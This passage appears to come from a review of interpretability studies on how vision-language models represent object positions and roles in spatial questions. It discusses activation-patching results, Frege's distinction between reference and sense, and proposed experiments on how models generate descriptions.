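These rates need controls because, with only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer counts as a reversal. In Kang and colleagues' tests of 11 models, spatial IDs reversed the answer in about 64% of cases in the median model, but noise of the same size also reversed it in about 30%. Song and colleagues compared their IDs with random directions of the same size, IDs from shuffled labels, and directions for the wrong axis, such as up and down for a question about left and right. All three had much weaker effects.

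The positions at the objects' names also depend on the image, as they should. Song and colleagues replaced the activations for the whole image with those from the scene with the objects swapped. This shifted the positions at the names and reversed 51 to 69% of the answers, averaged over all layers.

### A map before there are objects

An object's position seems to become attached to that particular object quite late. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, trained probes to recognise an object's position from the image vectors that covered it. The probes also gave that position for the empty background in line with the object, so each position formed a strip across the picture. Swapping only the vectors for two coloured squares didn't reliably change the model's answer, but swapping the strips around them did.

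This early part of the model organises information by place more than by object. It encodes position across the whole image, including where there is no object. The model links a position to the circle only later, at the words "red circle".

The coordinates come largely from the vision encoder's position code, which marks where each patch lies in the image. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reports that mirroring this code left to right without changing any pixels gave the same answer as flipping the image itself on 84 to 93% of left–right questions for three models. Some of this effect came from disrupting the code, though, since shifting it by half the image also reversed most answers.

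The language model can partly make up for missing coordinates. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed order information from the image vectors, accuracy fell a lot but stayed above chance, and the language model formed its own record of the order at the object vectors. Strengthening the coordinates throughout the image corrected 54.5% of the mistakes that a small Qwen model made on ordinary photographs, while strengthening random directions corrected 13.1%.

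### The role direction

A position alone doesn't settle the answer, because the same two positions give "left" or "right" depending on which object is the target. Song and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that marks this role. They compared the activation at an object's name when the object was the target with the activation at the same name when it was the reference, and averaged the differences:

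$$d_{\text{role}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,h_{o,\,\text{target}} - h_{o,\,\text{reference}}\,\right]$$

In "Is the red circle to the left or right of the blue square?", the target also comes first, so the difference could have come from word order alone. The average therefore also included a wording where the reference comes first: "Relative to the blue square, is the red circle on the left or right?" The differences for new objects pointed in much the same direction as the average.

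Grammar could still explain this. In both wordings, the target is the subject and the reference follows a preposition, so the direction might mark the subject of any sentence, even one without a comparison. A question like "Does the blue square have the red circle on its left or its right?" could test this, because the reference is the subject.

Subtracting the role direction at the target's name and adding it at the reference's name should roughly swap the roles. When Song and colleagues did this, the correct answer's lead over the opposite answer shrank more than it did with random directions of the same size, and the difference grew as they strengthened the intervention. So the role direction affects the answer, but a smaller lead is weaker evidence than the reversed answers seen with spatial IDs.

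They also tried strengthening the roles assigned by the question. They estimated the direction from drawings of shapes, chose the layer and strength on other drawings, and tested it on photographs. On one part of What'sUp, consistency when the roles were swapped improved for all nine combinations of model and input. With text input, Pixtral's consistency rose from 57.8 to 65.7% and its accuracy from 77.0 to 81.9%. LLaVA's consistency with text rose from 52.2 to 54.9% but its accuracy fell slightly, as one would expect if the intervention made the model's answers depend more on the roles without otherwise improving its performance.

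### Referent and sense

Paperno interprets these results through Frege's distinction between reference and sense. He treats the spatial ID as a property of the referent because it changes with the scene but stays the same when the roles change. The role direction depends on the question rather than the scene, so he treats it as a component of the sense. He concludes that the model encodes referent and sense separately, and that researchers can change one without changing the other.

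The experiments separate an object's location from the information requested about it. It is less clear whether this amounts to separating referent from sense.

One difficulty is that position is only a property of an object. Changing the spatial ID makes the model treat the red circle as if it were somewhere else, but "the red circle" still refers to the same object. Similarly, a file on a person can contain the wrong address and still be about that person. The calculation also removes everything specific to the circle, so, like a binding ID, the ID for "left" doesn't depend on which object is there.

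The model may not use the objects' names to work out what the objects are. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the activations at all the words of a question with those from a run on a different image. When the question was about spatial relations, a Qwen model's answer matched the different image in 98% of the synthetic scenes. When the model had to name an object, its answer matched the original image every time. In that task, the object's identity passed directly from the image to the last token.

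That route depends on the prompt, since the model relied more on the words when it was given a list of possible answers. When Salazar and colleagues blocked that route by stopping the last token from attending to the image, the model still named the objects about as well as before. They warn that blocking a route can show what a model can do rather than what it normally does. But their results give some reason to doubt that the activation at an object's name is a complete record of that object.

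The role direction is also an odd candidate for sense, because "the red circle" presents the circle in the same way whether it is target or reference. Paperno claims only that the role is a structural component of the sense. Describing the same circle as "the round shape" or "the shape beside the triangle" would be closer to Frege's two names for Venus. If the circle's position appeared at those words too, that would also be evidence of stability across expressions.

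Another problem is that swapping positions and swapping roles have the same effect on the answer. An intervention meant to change the role might have changed the position instead, and the answer would look the same. There are two ways to check:

- Change the role direction and ask where in the picture the circle is. The answer should stay the same.
- Exchange the positions and the roles together. The original answer should return, as it did when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged both sets of binding labels.

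Song and colleagues' scenes also make reference easy in one way, since the red circle remains a red circle when the objects swap places. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a model has to bind each colour to its shape to tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle.

The study is also narrow. It covers four relations, and the drawings place two or three objects at fixed points on a grid. The work on internal states used three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

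### Does training on images improve the text-only part?

Most of the vision-language models did better than their own backbones on the same written descriptions. Paperno speculates that training on images sharpens a model's representations of position and role, and that the improvement remains without an image. If so, perception might help a model organise information about objects even if reference doesn't require perception.

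The comparison can't establish this, because vision-language models have had several kinds of additional training, any of which might have helped. There are also exceptions, such as Qwen3-VL 8B, which was less accurate than its backbone on descriptions of the drawings (83.1% against 85.8%).

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, tested the idea under more controlled conditions. They trained a small transformer on texts such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by a letter for each shape, and asked which letter went with the red one. The model never saw more than eight objects in training, and they tested it on longer lists:

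| Training | Accuracy on longer lists of text |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with meaningless tokens inserted | 57.5% |
| Text, then images, then both | 69.5% |
| The same, with meaningless tokens inserted | 83.6% |

Training on images helped a lot, but inserting meaningless tokens, which have nothing to do with perception, produced nearly two thirds of the same gain. Buzeta and colleagues found that the text-only model relied almost entirely on an item's place in the list. Training on images made this shortcut unreliable, and the model began to match items by their content instead, which corresponds to the lexical mechanism in the earlier binding experiments. The images may therefore have helped by making the model rely less on position, rather than by connecting words to things.

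### Which comes first: the object, the description or the words?

Paperno's own question is about how a model produces a description. He sets out three hypotheses:

1. *Pipeline.* The model settles which object it will describe, then which properties to mention, then the words.
2. *Form first.* Word statistics produce a description, and the referent is whatever happens to fit it.
3. *Joint.* Object and description settle together, and the stages exist only in the researcher's account.

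Older programs for describing objects followed the pipeline. A well-known algorithm by Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter (1995) starts with a given object and goes through its properties in a fixed order, keeping each one that rules out at least one of the other objects in the scene. The algorithm finishes before the program produces any words.

To decide between the hypotheses, Paperno proposes having a model complete "The blue square is to the right of". The target is always the same red circle in the same place, and only a third object changes. "The circle" is enough to identify the target if the third object is a triangle, but the model needs to output "the red circle" if the third object is a green circle.

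A researcher would first check that the third object changes the model's wording. At each layer, they would then use a probe to find the position of the object the model is about to describe, and convert the activation after "the" into word probabilities to see whether "red" or "circle" is more likely. Finding the object decodable at an earlier layer than the third object's effect on word choice would support the pipeline, while finding both at the same layer would support the joint hypothesis. Paperno also considers whether the contrast between "circle" and "red circle" is already present in the image vectors, before the model has chosen anything to describe.

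The two measurements may not be equally sensitive, because researchers train the probe to find the object but don't train the conversion into words. The object could therefore appear first only because the probe is better at detecting it. Interventions would allow a fairer comparison. At each layer, a researcher could insert the activation from a run where the model was about to describe a different object and, separately, one from a run with a different third object. Under the pipeline hypothesis, there should be a layer where these insertions change which object the model describes but not yet whether it mentions the colour.
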